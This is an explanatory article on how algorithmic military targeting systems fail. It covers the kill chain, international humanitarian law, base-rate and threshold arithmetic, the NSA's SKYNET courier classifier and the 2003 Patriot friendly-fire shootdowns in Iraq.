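# How algorithmic targeting systems fail: widening scope, and errors that are hard to audit

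## What a targeting system does and what the law asks of it

In the military, targeting means choosing what to attack and how. *Joint Publication 3-60* (U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) defines it as selecting targets, setting their priority and matching a suitable response to each. A target may be a building, a piece of equipment, a person, an organisation or something virtual.

Algorithmic targeting systems are computer programs that do part of this work. Many are decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for people who approve the attack. Others are autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack a target without further human action. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support systems to the 1970s, when developers built them from hand-made decision trees, and notes that autonomous weapons have also existed for decades. Developers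 now train many of these systems on data instead, and militaries collect more images and signals than human analysts could read unaided.

Either kind of system can lead to an attack on the wrong person or place if its model of a target is poor or if it searches more widely than intended. Scope expansion means that attacks reach more people or things, cover more places, or happen more often than originally intended.

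### From finding a target to assessing the strike

Under US doctrine, attacks are part of a six-phase cycle. A commander sets objectives. Staff study the enemy and develop a list of targets, then work out which weapons or other means could affect each one. The commander approves a list and assigns forces, units plan and fly the missions, and analysts assess the results. The fifth phase, mission planning and execution, contains a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Its colloquial name, the kill chain, appears in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*. NATO (2016) has a nearly identical chain, with "exploit" added before the assessment.

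Suppose an army wants to find truck-mounted rocket launchers in satellite images of a province. In the find step, a program scans the images, marks objects that resemble a launcher and gives each one a score. The Joint Chiefs call such a detection an emerging target, meaning only that it merits a closer look. Staff may pursue it at once, pass it to slower planning, keep watching it, or discard it. They may also add it to the no-strike list, a register of places and things that law or policy protects from attack.

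The fix step produces a positive identification of the object and its exact location. Analysts turn more sensors on it, perhaps radar, drone video and radio intercepts, and combine the results, with software doing much of the merging. Combining sources strengthens the identification only if the sources are independent. If someone interpreted an intercept in light of the satellite image, the intercept adds little to that image. Sensors then track the truck. If they lose it, staff have to repeat the fix and possibly the find, because the truck that reappears may be a different one.

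In the target step, officers check the candidate against the law, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, estimate the harm to nearby civilians, choose a weapon and obtain approval. Decision-support software can rank the candidates and the possible courses of action. Separate "weaponeering" programs use data on weapons, delivery and accuracy to propose the pairing of weapon and target that uses the fewest forces. The Air Force notes that the target step can be the longest because it has so many requirements, and that staff can speed it up by working on several steps in parallel.

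The engage step sends the order to the crew, and the assess step examines the result. The Joint Chiefs describe machine-readable damage reports that automatically update target databases, and those updates inform the next round of targeting. If analysts record a burnt-out delivery truck as a destroyed launcher, the false entry stays in the data that later planners use.

An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete most of this chain alone, with a much shorter approval process. Even so, the Joint Chiefs wrote in 2018 that no single tool automated the whole targeting process. They classed their existing automation as decision support and warned staff against relying on it for expertise. They gave the example of weather data passing from machine to machine, so that an officer takes a risk based on figures that have expired or that no forecaster has reviewed.

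### Four different things called "AI"

Wood and colleagues argue that debate about military AI goes wrong because people use one word for many systems, and a criticism that applies to one often does not apply to another. Four of these systems need to be distinguished.

A database of known sites stores records that some people enter and others look up, and it doesn't recognise anything itself. Each record gives a place's coordinates, an identifying number and a description of its function. The main American one in the 2018 doctrine was the Modernized Integrated Database, which held the national target lists and no-strike lists and replicated continuously among hundreds of nodes. The typical error is a record that was wrong from the start or has gone out of date, and replication spreads it to other nodes.

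A classifier sorts inputs into categories. Developers train it on labelled examples, and it scores new inputs by their resemblance to those examples. The inputs can be images of vehicles or records of people, such as their phone calls and changes of address. Classifiers tend to fail on whatever their training left out. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) illustrates this with a target recogniser that does well in clear weather but fails in fog, and a vision system trained on desert that struggles in jungle. The paper reports no trials of its own, but the weakness is familiar, and a successful field demonstration in one setting may not expose it.

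Language models produce text, and vendors advertise them for writing briefings, drafting reports and explaining situations. Their characteristic fault is hallucination, which means producing plausible statements that are false. An officer who asks whether there are launchers near a village may get a fluent paragraph whether or not any image supports it.

An autonomous weapon may contain a classifier or something much simpler. Wood and colleagues count anti-radar missiles such as the American Shrike among the older examples. A newer missile, the South Korean Cheongeom, can capture fixed targets without an operator in an emergency, using an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this equals 3.7 to 9.25 hours of film, depending on the frame rate, and doubt that it is enough. The comparison with film is loose because the developers probably chose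 still frames carefully. The variety of the images matters more than their number, and the published figure doesn't measure it.

Commercial products often combine several of these. According to Palantir, the US company that makes it, MetaConstellation merges data from satellites, radars and social media, runs image and text classifiers over them, sends alerts when a user's rules are met, and answers questions in plain English. The US military's Maven Smart System also combines several parts. A mistake in such a product can start in one part and show up in another, so saying "the AI got it wrong" about a strike doesn't identify where the error began.

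Wood and colleagues point out that a tool for processing intelligence and a tool for nominating targets can make the same mistake. The consequences depend on what people do with the output, so a product's label doesn't settle how dangerous its errors are. One risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

### The vocabulary of a search

The target specification describes, in rules, features or examples, what a system should look for. In the search for rocket launchers, staff might write a rule (a long vehicle with a rack of tubes at the rear) or supply several thousand labelled pictures of launchers. The target profile is the set of sensor readings or data patterns that the system treats as matching the specification, in this case certain arrangements of pixels. The two can differ. A flatbed truck carrying drainage pipes may fit the profile although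 nobody would include it in the specification, and a launcher under a tarpaulin may not fit the profile.

The search space is all the people, objects, places and times that the system examines for matches. In this example, it might be every vehicle in every image of the province over one week. Adding another month of images or a second province enlarges it.

The threshold is the score above which the system or its users treat a candidate as a target. If scores run from 0 to 1 and staff lower the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6, they will normally flag more launchers and more pipe trucks. The threshold can be a setting in the software or a habit among analysts, who may come to approve anything above a certain score without being ordered to.

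A pipe truck that the system marks as a launcher is a false positive. Precision is the share of marked candidates that are targets. If the system marks 50 vehicles and 30 of them are launchers, its precision is 60 percent. The base rate is the share of all objects in the search space that are targets. With 40 launchers among 20,000 vehicles, it is 0.2 percent. A low base rate lowers precision even when the classifier is good, so a test with many launchers can overstate the system's precision in a province with few. Browne and Bailey want militaries to measure false positives and missed targets across many conditions before they field a system. They add that an error rate of 5 percent may be tolerable in a tool that makes recommendations but not in one that controls a lethal weapon.

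Auditability is how far a later investigator can reconstruct what the system showed, what people did with it, and why. After a strike on the pipe truck, an investigator would want the original image, its score, the threshold at the time, what was on the analyst's screen, and the approving officer's reasons. They would also need the exact version of the classifier, because developers may have retrained it since, and the new version may score the same image differently. Browne and Bailey's proposed standard therefore includes version control, independent audits, and contract terms that prevent a military from being stuck with a model it cannot inspect.

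### Planned targets and targets found during operations

Doctrine also divides targeting by the time available. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about early enough to schedule, and the Air Force normally works 72 to 96 hours ahead. Dynamic targeting covers targets that emerge or change during the current period of operations, usually 24 hours long, and staff may have to finish it within minutes. The Australian Defence Force's *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* (2009) adopted the same two terms in place of "planned" and "immediate" to match allied usage. The Air Force warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. For example, a building that analysts have watched for weeks may become a target only when a particular person walks in.

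Errors enter the two kinds of targeting in different ways. For example, analysts may have correctly identified a launcher depot two years ago, but the army has since moved out and a haulage firm has moved in. If the record still lists a depot, a strike on it can go wrong even though nobody misread an image, and days of planning do not help if everyone plans from the same record. A fresh look at the site before the attack does help. The Joint Chiefs provide for a further check by also passing planned targets through the kill chain during execution, where staff confirm earlier decisions and may change or cancel them. How much this protects against outdated records depends on whether staff examine the site again or only the file.

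When a target appears suddenly, such as a truck on a road, the information about it is new and there is little time to act. The Joint Chiefs require the same general standards of diligence for such a target but accept that staff may know it in less detail before they attack. The Air Force warns more bluntly that a compressed decision leaves too little time for detailed coordination and so adds risk, including to non-combatants. Commanders have to weigh that risk against the danger of letting the target go. Errors here are more likely to come from a misread image or a mistaken track, which correcting old database records would not prevent.

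### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The law of armed conflict governs both routes. Three rules in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, matter most for targeting software.

Under the principle of distinction in Article 48, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralization offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Article 50(1) requires that a person be considered a civilian in case of doubt, and Article 52(3) sets a similar presumption for places such as houses and schools.

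The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule limits the harm an attacker may do to people around a real launcher, but it does not make a truck carrying pipes a lawful target.

Article 57, on precautions in attack, requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its objectives are military. They must also choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians. The attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military.

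According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), forces may target combatants, fighters, and civilians who directly participate in hostilities. The last category is hard to turn into a target profile because it depends on what a person is doing at the time, and a sensor may record only where the person went or whom they called.

A treaty binds only the states that join it, but customary law also binds states outside the treaty. US doctrine shares much of the Protocol's content. The Joint Chiefs use its definition of a military objective and state that forces must cancel an attack if the target turns out to be unlawful. However, they read the definition more broadly, to include objects that sustain an enemy's war effort. They also use softer wording on verification, saying that planners "should ensure" that forces attack military objectives.

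The word "feasible" limits what the law requires of an attacker. Queguiner, in a Red Cross review article on precautions, treats Article 57 as the primary source of an attacker's duties and ends with this limit. When Algeria joined the Protocol, it declared that feasible precautions are those that the circumstances, information and means available at the time allow, in a text reproduced by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property. On that reading, a mistaken strike is not automatically a breach, since the attackers may have checked all they could. But if a recent image of the depot was available and there were days to examine it, a match in a database is weak evidence that they did everything feasible.

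## How a search for targets widens: the arithmetic and the SKYNET figures

The more false matches a search produces, the less any one match proves. When targets are rare, even software that seldom errs can produce many false matches. The same arithmetic would apply to a clerk searching a card index, but software can search millions of records at once.

### Precision in a large search

Suppose a system examines N candidates, and a share p of them, the base rate, are real targets. There are then Np real targets and N(1 − p) others. Two more numbers describe the system at its current threshold. The hit rate, t, is the share of real targets that it marks. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of everyone else that it marks. The list therefore holds Npt real targets and N(1 − p)f errors, and its total length is

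N(pt + (1 − p)f).

Dividing the real targets by the whole list gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

A false-positive rate of 1 percent means that one non-target in a hundred ends up on the list. If there are very many non-targets, the ones wrongly listed can outnumber the real targets on the list. The share of the list that is wrong can therefore be very different from the false-positive rate, though people often confuse the two.

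In an invented example, an army uses a system to search the records of 1,000,000 people, of whom 1 percent, or 10,000, are fighters. The system has a hit rate of 80 percent, so it marks 8,000 of the fighters. Its false-positive rate is 1 percent, so it also marks 9,900 of the 990,000 civilians. Its precision, the share of marked people who are fighters, is therefore only about 45 percent, even though it classifies 99 percent of the civilians correctly.

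Staff then lower the threshold to find some of the 2,000 fighters they missed. The hit rate rises to 90 percent and the false-positive rate to 3 percent. The list now has 9,000 fighters and 29,700 non-fighters, so its precision is 23 percent. The change added 20,800 names, of which only 1,000, or under 5 percent, are fighters. Anyone deciding whether to lower a threshold should check the precision of the added names separately, because it can be much lower than the precision of the whole list.

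Suppose that staff return to the first threshold and search only 100,000 of these people, perhaps the residents of a few districts, and that 8 percent of them are fighters. The system marks 6,400 fighters and 920 other people, so its precision is 87 percent with the same software. The narrow search finds 1,600 fewer fighters than the wide one and wrongly marks 8,980 fewer people. If staff later extend it to the remaining 900,000 people, only 15 percent of the additional people marked will be fighters.

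This comparison assumes that t and f are the same in both groups, which may be untrue. Civilians who live among fighters share their roads, shops and phone contacts, so the system may mark more of them by mistake. If the false-positive rate among the 100,000 were 3 percent, the system would wrongly mark 2,760 civilians and its precision would be 70 percent, so narrowing the search would still help, but less than the comparison suggests.

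The formula describes the list before anyone reviews it. A second source of evidence can make the list much more accurate. Suppose another sensor confirms 80 percent of the fighters on the first list of 17,900 names and only 10 percent of the others. That leaves 6,400 fighters and 990 errors, a precision of 87 percent. If the second source is not independent of the first, analysts may confirm nearly everyone, and the precision will hardly change.

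### Why the highest scores are overestimates

A lower threshold adds weak candidates, but attacking only the candidates with the highest scores is also risky, because those scores are too high on average. A candidate can score highly because it strongly resembles a target or because random errors raised its score, and selecting the top scores selects for both.

Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that when analysts estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased (neither too high nor too low overall).

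The simplest model treats a score as a true value plus noise. Let the true values in the population have mean m and variance v, and let the noise have mean zero and variance w. If both follow the normal bell curve, a candidate with score s has an expected true value of

m + (v / (v + w)) × (s − m).

The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so the expected true value lies between the score and the population average. Suppose that true values average 20, and that both the true values and the noise have a standard deviation of 10. The fraction is then one half, so a person who scores 60 has an expected true value of 40. That person would pass a threshold of 50, although their true value is probably below it. If their phone records were thin and the noise had a standard deviation of 20, their expected true value would be only 28. Two people with the same score can therefore deserve quite different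 levels of suspicion.

A larger search makes the problem worse. Suppose nobody being searched is a target, so every true value is zero and the scores are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three scores will average 0.85, the highest of a thousand about 3.2, and the highest of 55 million about 5.6. In a big enough population, the person with the highest score will look remarkable even though they are not a target.

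How much this matters depends on how clearly targets differ from everything else. In their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler replaced some faulty simulation results but kept the finding that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options lie further apart. Searching for a rocket launcher among family cars should therefore cause less trouble than searching for a courier among other travellers. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler addressed the problem with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, a method that pulls noisy estimates towards the average of their group. Analysts need a fair idea of that average to use the method, and they may not have one for a hidden group in a new region.

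A related idea is Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", where "target" means a goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it from a remark by Charles Goodhart on monetary economics to the version that Marilyn Strathern popularised. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, two of which apply directly to ranked lists. In the regressional kind, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. This is the optimizer's curse again, and a Bayesian correction can deal with it. In the extremal kind, which is harder to anticipate, choosing the most extreme cases leads outside the range where the correlation held. For example, frequent travel may be a fair sign of a courier among people who travel a little more than average, but the most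 frequent travellers may be bus drivers.

The usual response to a poor list is to raise the threshold, but whether this works depends on the kind of errors in the scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a model in which a score is the sum of a goal, here the true value, and an error. It finds only a very weak form of the law when the errors are normally distributed, so higher scores remain better evidence. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, very large errors are common enough that, among the top scores, a higher score goes with a lower true value. For example, a database fault that merges two people's phone records could produce an impossible travel history and a very high score. Raising the threshold would keep that record and remove more ordinary ones.

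### Six routes to a wider scope

Scope expansion can come from the software, from the data or from an order, and each calls for a different remedy.

Widening a search is normally a policy decision. A commander adds a province, a month of records or a new source of data, and the software stays the same. If the base rate also stays the same, doubling the number of candidates doubles the number of errors and leaves precision unchanged. But the base rate usually falls as the search widens, because people tend to search first where they expect to find the most targets.

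Lowering the threshold is usually a policy decision too. Officers may do it because they have run out of names or a superior wants more strikes. Officers reportedly had this choice with Lavender, an Israeli system that scored people in Gaza. Retraining a classifier can have the same effect by accident. If its scores drift upwards, a threshold of 0.8 admits more people even though nobody changed the setting. Staff can detect this software fault by comparing the old and new versions on the same records.

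A profile that is too broad marks things that the specification would exclude. In Iraq in 2003, the profile that US Patriot air-defence batteries used for hostile missiles also fitted friendly aircraft. Such a fault lies with the software and whoever tested it. If the specification itself is too broad, such as "any man carrying a rifle" in a place where farmers carry rifles, the software may be following it perfectly, and the fault lies with the people who wrote the specification.

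A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what the searchers care about, and it can fail on a new population. Suppose developers learn from one city that people in hiding often change SIM cards. In a region where ordinary customers change cards to get cheaper calls, the same habit is very weak evidence that someone is hiding. The model has a technical weakness, but someone also decided to use it where nobody had tested it.

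An out-of-date record can cause an error without any classifier, as in Minab, Iran, where a strike hit a school in February 2026. If 2 percent of 5,000 entries went out of date each year and nobody corrected them, nearly 300 would be wrong after three years, even if nobody added a name. This is a failure of data maintenance, and a better recognition model would not fix it unless staff used the model to re-examine the sites.

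Finally, a search can widen because people decide to admit new classes of target, which is a policy decision whatever software helps to carry it out. US drone policy has allowed "signature strikes", which are attacks on people whose behaviour fits a pattern but whose names the attackers may not know. According to the campaign group Reprieve, it emerged in 2015 that President Obama had signed a secret order letting such strikes continue in Pakistan.

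Precision is a bad guide to this last kind of widening, because it can rise. In the invented search of 1,000,000 people, suppose that the army redefines "fighter" to include another 20,000 people, such as clerks and drivers, which raises the base rate to 3 percent, and that the system detects them equally well. The list grows from 17,900 names to 33,700, and its precision rises from 45 to 71 percent, because people who would have counted as errors now count as successes. The new definition doesn't make any of the added people lawful targets. An audit that checked only whether the list matched the army's definition would miss the change.

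### The case for a better classifier

A more accurate classifier reduces wrongful attacks if the number of attacks stays the same. If an army will carry out 1,000 attacks whatever tools it has, and chooses its targets at random from the first list in the example, about 553 of the attacks will be errors. If it uses a classifier with the same hit rate but a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, precision rises to 89 percent and the number of errors falls to about 110.

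Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* points out that informants and soldiers calling in air strikes also make mistakes, and finds no particular reason in the law of armed conflict to treat metadata analysis as inherently different from them. Refusing to use the classifier would not protect people if the informants used instead were wrong more often.

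The argument depends on the number of people attacked staying fixed. With the better classifier in this example, the army could attack about five times as many people and make the same number of errors as before. Software that produces names with little labor removes one limit on the number of attacks, and only commanders can set another. They may use the better classifier to make fewer errors or to carry out more strikes. An accuracy figure doesn't show which they chose, so an investigator also needs the length of the list and the number of attacks.

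### What the NSA tested in Pakistan

SKYNET is one of the few real programs with published numbers for this arithmetic. The US National Security Agency (NSA) used it to look for people whose movements and phone use resembled those of couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked slides about the program, which the news site The Intercept published in May 2015.

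The main slides, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), are dated 5 June 2012. The analysts searched about 55 million "selectors" (identifiers such as phone numbers), which were all those seen in Pakistan that had not left the Afghanistan–Pakistan area. News reports often described these as 55 million people, but one person may have several numbers, and a courier who keeps changing SIM cards certainly would.

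The analysts computed 80 features of calling and travel behaviour for each selector. A second set of slides, which The Intercept published at the same time, gives examples of what the program looked for: trips between Peshawar and Lahore, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, phones that only receive calls, overnight trips and visits to airports. These are all proxies with innocent explanations.

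The examples of real couriers were seven pairs of a phone number and a SIM identity. The analysts held out one pair at a time, trained the model on the other six, and checked how highly it scored the missing one. They treated random Pakistani selectors as non-targets. Their earliest detector averaged the features of the known couriers and ranked selectors by closeness to that average. In initial experiments it had an equal error rate of 10 to 20 percent, which means that at one threshold it missed that share of couriers and wrongly marked the same share of non-targets. It did much worse when the analysts compared couriers only with selectors that had stayed in the region. At a setting that missed half of the couriers, it wrongly marked 20 or 43 percent of non-targets, depending on the features used. The proxy lost much of its value when the comparison group changed, as in the fourth route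 to a wider scope.

The analysts then tried a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. It still missed half of the couriers, and its false-positive rate was 0.18 percent. To get more training data, they took phone numbers from intelligence reports containing the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers that had "interesting" travel patterns. The false-positive rate fell to 0.008 percent. But the new examples are weak ground truth, because a number in a report about couriers may not belong to a courier. By choosing examples for their travel patterns, the analysts also partly decided in advance what the classifier would learn.

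### The error rates applied to 55 million selectors

At a false positive rate of 0.18 percent, a search of 55 million selectors produces about 99,000 false positives. At 0.008 percent, it produces 4,400. The analysts gave no estimate of how many couriers there were, so nobody can calculate the precision from the slides alone. If couriers used 100 selectors in the whole region, the better classifier would flag 4,450 selectors, of which couriers used 50, a precision of about 1 percent. For half of its list to be correct, couriers would have to use about 8,800 selectors.

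These totals are imprecise because they are based on very small counts. Among 100,000 test selectors, 0.008 percent is only eight, so chance could have a large effect on the scaled-up total. The hit rate rests on seven examples. If the system finds four of the seven, the standard 95 percent confidence interval for its true hit rate runs from about 18 to 90 percent. Even that wide interval assumes the examples are independent, and couriers for the same organisation may not be.

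The slides also include the mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by each held-out courier's position in the ranking, so a perfect detector would score 1. This score worsened from 1/9.9 to 1/14 with the extra training data, even though the false-positive rate improved. With so few couriers, the drop may mean little, and so may some of the improvement in the false-positive rate.

Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, was harsher in 2016. He told the technology site Ars Technica that the NSA's assessment was worthless if it had used the same records for training and testing, according to Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016). The slides describe a held-out test for the seven couriers. They mention 100,000 random selectors for both training and testing, but don't make clear whether the two sets were different.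 Ball's point about how few known examples there were applies in either case.

The analysts also scored all 55 million selectors and looked at the top 500. Because the list's length was fixed, the result offers some evidence for the argument that a better classifier helps when output doesn't grow. A random 500 would have contained, on average, 0.64 selectors that the NSA had already "tasked", meaning placed under surveillance. The random forest trained on known couriers found 5, and the version with extra training data found 21, so both lists did concentrate people who already interested the agency.

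The result is weaker evidence that the system could find couriers. The figure of 0.64 in 500 implies that the agency had tasked roughly 70,000 of the 55 million selectors, far more than could plausibly be couriers. Among the top hits visible in the slides, The Intercept (2015) found supposed members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, but also officers of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone labelled only "Sikh Extremist". The extra training numbers came from the agency's own reports, so some may already have been tasked. The slides don't show whether the analysts removed those before counting successes. The other 479 of the top 500 selectors could be new discoveries or errors. The analysts called their results preliminary and wrote that much remained to be done.

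### The journalist in the results

According to one slide, the highest-scoring selector among those that travelled to Peshawar and Lahore was "probably" that of Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and adds that he works for Al Jazeera. Some accounts made him the top result in all of Pakistan, which the slide doesn't support.

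Zaidan denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received his taped messages, and his work required him to meet militants. A reporter who travels to meet hidden sources can leave much the same phone records as a courier who travels to meet hidden leaders. The Committee to Protect Journalists (2015) warned against treating ordinary newsgathering as evidence of terrorism. If Zaidan's denial is true, his case shows how a proxy that fits more than one occupation can produce a false positive, and how an unusual but innocent life can produce an extreme score.

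Zaidan was already under suspicion, though, before the classifier flagged him. The slide shows a number for him from a US terrorist watch list, and The Intercept inferred that the government already had a file on him. The slides contain no evidence for the designation, and the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence's office declined to explain it. The analysts used Zaidan to show that the method worked. If the watch-list entry was wrong, the classifier had only reproduced an existing mistake, and the analysts took the agreement for confirmation.

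### The claim that thousands died

In February 2016 Ars Technica argued that the program might have mislabelled thousands of innocent Pakistanis, and raised the possibility that its results were used in drone strikes. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* repeated the claim in its strongest form. It linked the faulty training method to the 2,500 to 4,000 people killed by US drones and suggested that most of them may have been innocent.

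The error rates cannot support that number. They give a count of wrongly marked selectors, 99,000, which is many times the total number of deaths, so most marked people were never killed. US strikes in Pakistan began in 2004, eight years before the slides reported these preliminary results. Unless an earlier version was in use, SKYNET could not have chosen the people killed in those years.

Martin Robbins replied in *The Guardian* by asking whether and how anyone had used SKYNET as a basis for strikes. Just Security, which reported his reply, thought the program probably did not select targets alone and that such analysis was more likely one of several sources for human decision-makers. The second set of slides fits this reading, since it includes a "human in the loop" who evaluates and prioritises travel reports, and describes more analysis of phones and meetings as the next step. However,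 Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", which makes it plausible that phone data contributed to strikes, though he was not speaking about SKYNET's scores.

Zaidan later sued the US government, alleging that SKYNET had put him on a kill list. A federal judge dismissed his claim in 2018 for lack of standing, because he had not plausibly connected the SKYNET list to the kill list and had not identified anyone on the SKYNET list who became the target of a strike. The judge ruled on what Zaidan could allege from public information and did not examine the government's records to see whether the lists were connected.

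Even a correct match would not have settled whether a strike was lawful. Just Security says that membership of a suspect network is not enough to make someone a target. It also notes that the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* at the time rejected Additional Protocol I's legal presumption that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt. Neither the manual nor the protocol sets a minimum precision for a list of names, so commanders must judge how much doubt a score leaves and what further checks are feasible.

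## Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003: a target profile that fitted friendly aircraft

Errors involving the US Army's Patriot air-defence system in Iraq killed three coalition airmen in March and April 2003, whereas nobody has publicly tied SKYNET's errors to a particular death.

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station, where two operators watch symbols move across a digital map of the sky. Software sorts each radar track into a type, such as aircraft or ballistic missile. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, describes two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it close to an autonomous weapon.

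Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a US system of the early 1970s built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower and more crowded airspace, where Hawley thinks misclassified tracks are considerably more likely.

The batteries' job in Iraq was to shoot down short-range ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

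### The Tornado, 22 March

A Patriot missile hit a British Tornado bomber at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March in London), killing the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams, instantly. The bomber was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, and was flying at just under 18,000 feet. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry.

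The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their radar began to track the Tornado. The computer compared the track's flight profile and other characteristics with programmed criteria for each kind of threat. The criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar, were very broad because they had to cover the many models available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent, and a symbol on the screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming directly at the battery. Such a missile comes down towards the radar it is homing on, and an aircraft descending to a nearby airfield can briefly follow a similar path.

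The specification, or intended target, was a missile attacking the battery. The profile used to recognise one was a certain kind of descent by something that did not identify itself as friendly. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. A tighter profile might have missed a weapon Iraq was not known to have, but the broad one put every aircraft on a similar approach at risk.

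Electronic identification should have told the two apart. In identification friend or foe (IFF), a ground station sends a signal and a friendly aircraft automatically replies with a code. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and there was also an encrypted code, Mode 4. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery. Its Mode 4 equipment worked and sent a query, but got no reply.

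The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and that some power failures might not trigger a cockpit warning. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any query during the mission. If the fault disabled both modes, the missing Mode 1 codes may have made no difference to this aircraft, although the board counted them as a contributory factor.

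The criteria treated the lack of a reply as a sign of a missile, so a broken transponder both removed a safeguard and helped the Tornado fit the profile.

The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little time spent on false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace picture. The Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for a return to base, but the planners who wrote them had not accounted for the Patriot batteries' locations.

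US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. It found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder, but the RAF board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, along with Patriot's criteria, rules of engagement and training. The difference matters because repairing the Tornado's transponder would not have protected the next aircraft whose transponder failed.

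### The F-16, 24 March

About a day later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 some 30 miles south of Najaf, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Some reports date the encounter to 25 March. The pilot fired first, destroying the battery's radar dish with an anti-radiation missile but hurting no one. Another Patriot crew had mistaken the Tornado for this type of missile.

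In this case a person made the identification error that led to the attack. The Defense Science Board reported that the battery was "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes another F-16 pilot, who was unapologetic and complained that Patriot crews were "locking us up on a regular basis". If he was right, Patriot radars had locked onto friendly aircraft more often than the three known incidents suggest, though a radar lock does not prove that the crew or the computer had classified the aircraft as hostile.

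### The F/A-18, 2 April

A Patriot missile killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, near Karbala as he was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. In his last email home, he had listed avoiding Patriot missiles among his main concerns, according to UPI (2003).

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's summary of its investigation. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the air-defence command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was protecting. Each report made the operators more confident in the other reports. The command centre then ordered two missiles to be launched. The summary did not explain why so many people had mistaken a jet for a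 much faster missile.

Hawley adds a reason and describes the order differently. He writes that the system reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference between radars. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so a battery in automatic mode could not fire until someone switched a launcher to ready. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

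On this account, a safeguard adopted after the first accident helped cause the second, because it turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. The interceptor was a newer type, the PAC-3, which uses its own seeker to steer into its target. The false track led it to a place where there was no missile, and its seeker picked up the F/A-18 instead. The Tornado was a real aircraft that fitted too broad a profile, whereas this track was false from the start, and narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have prevented the launch.

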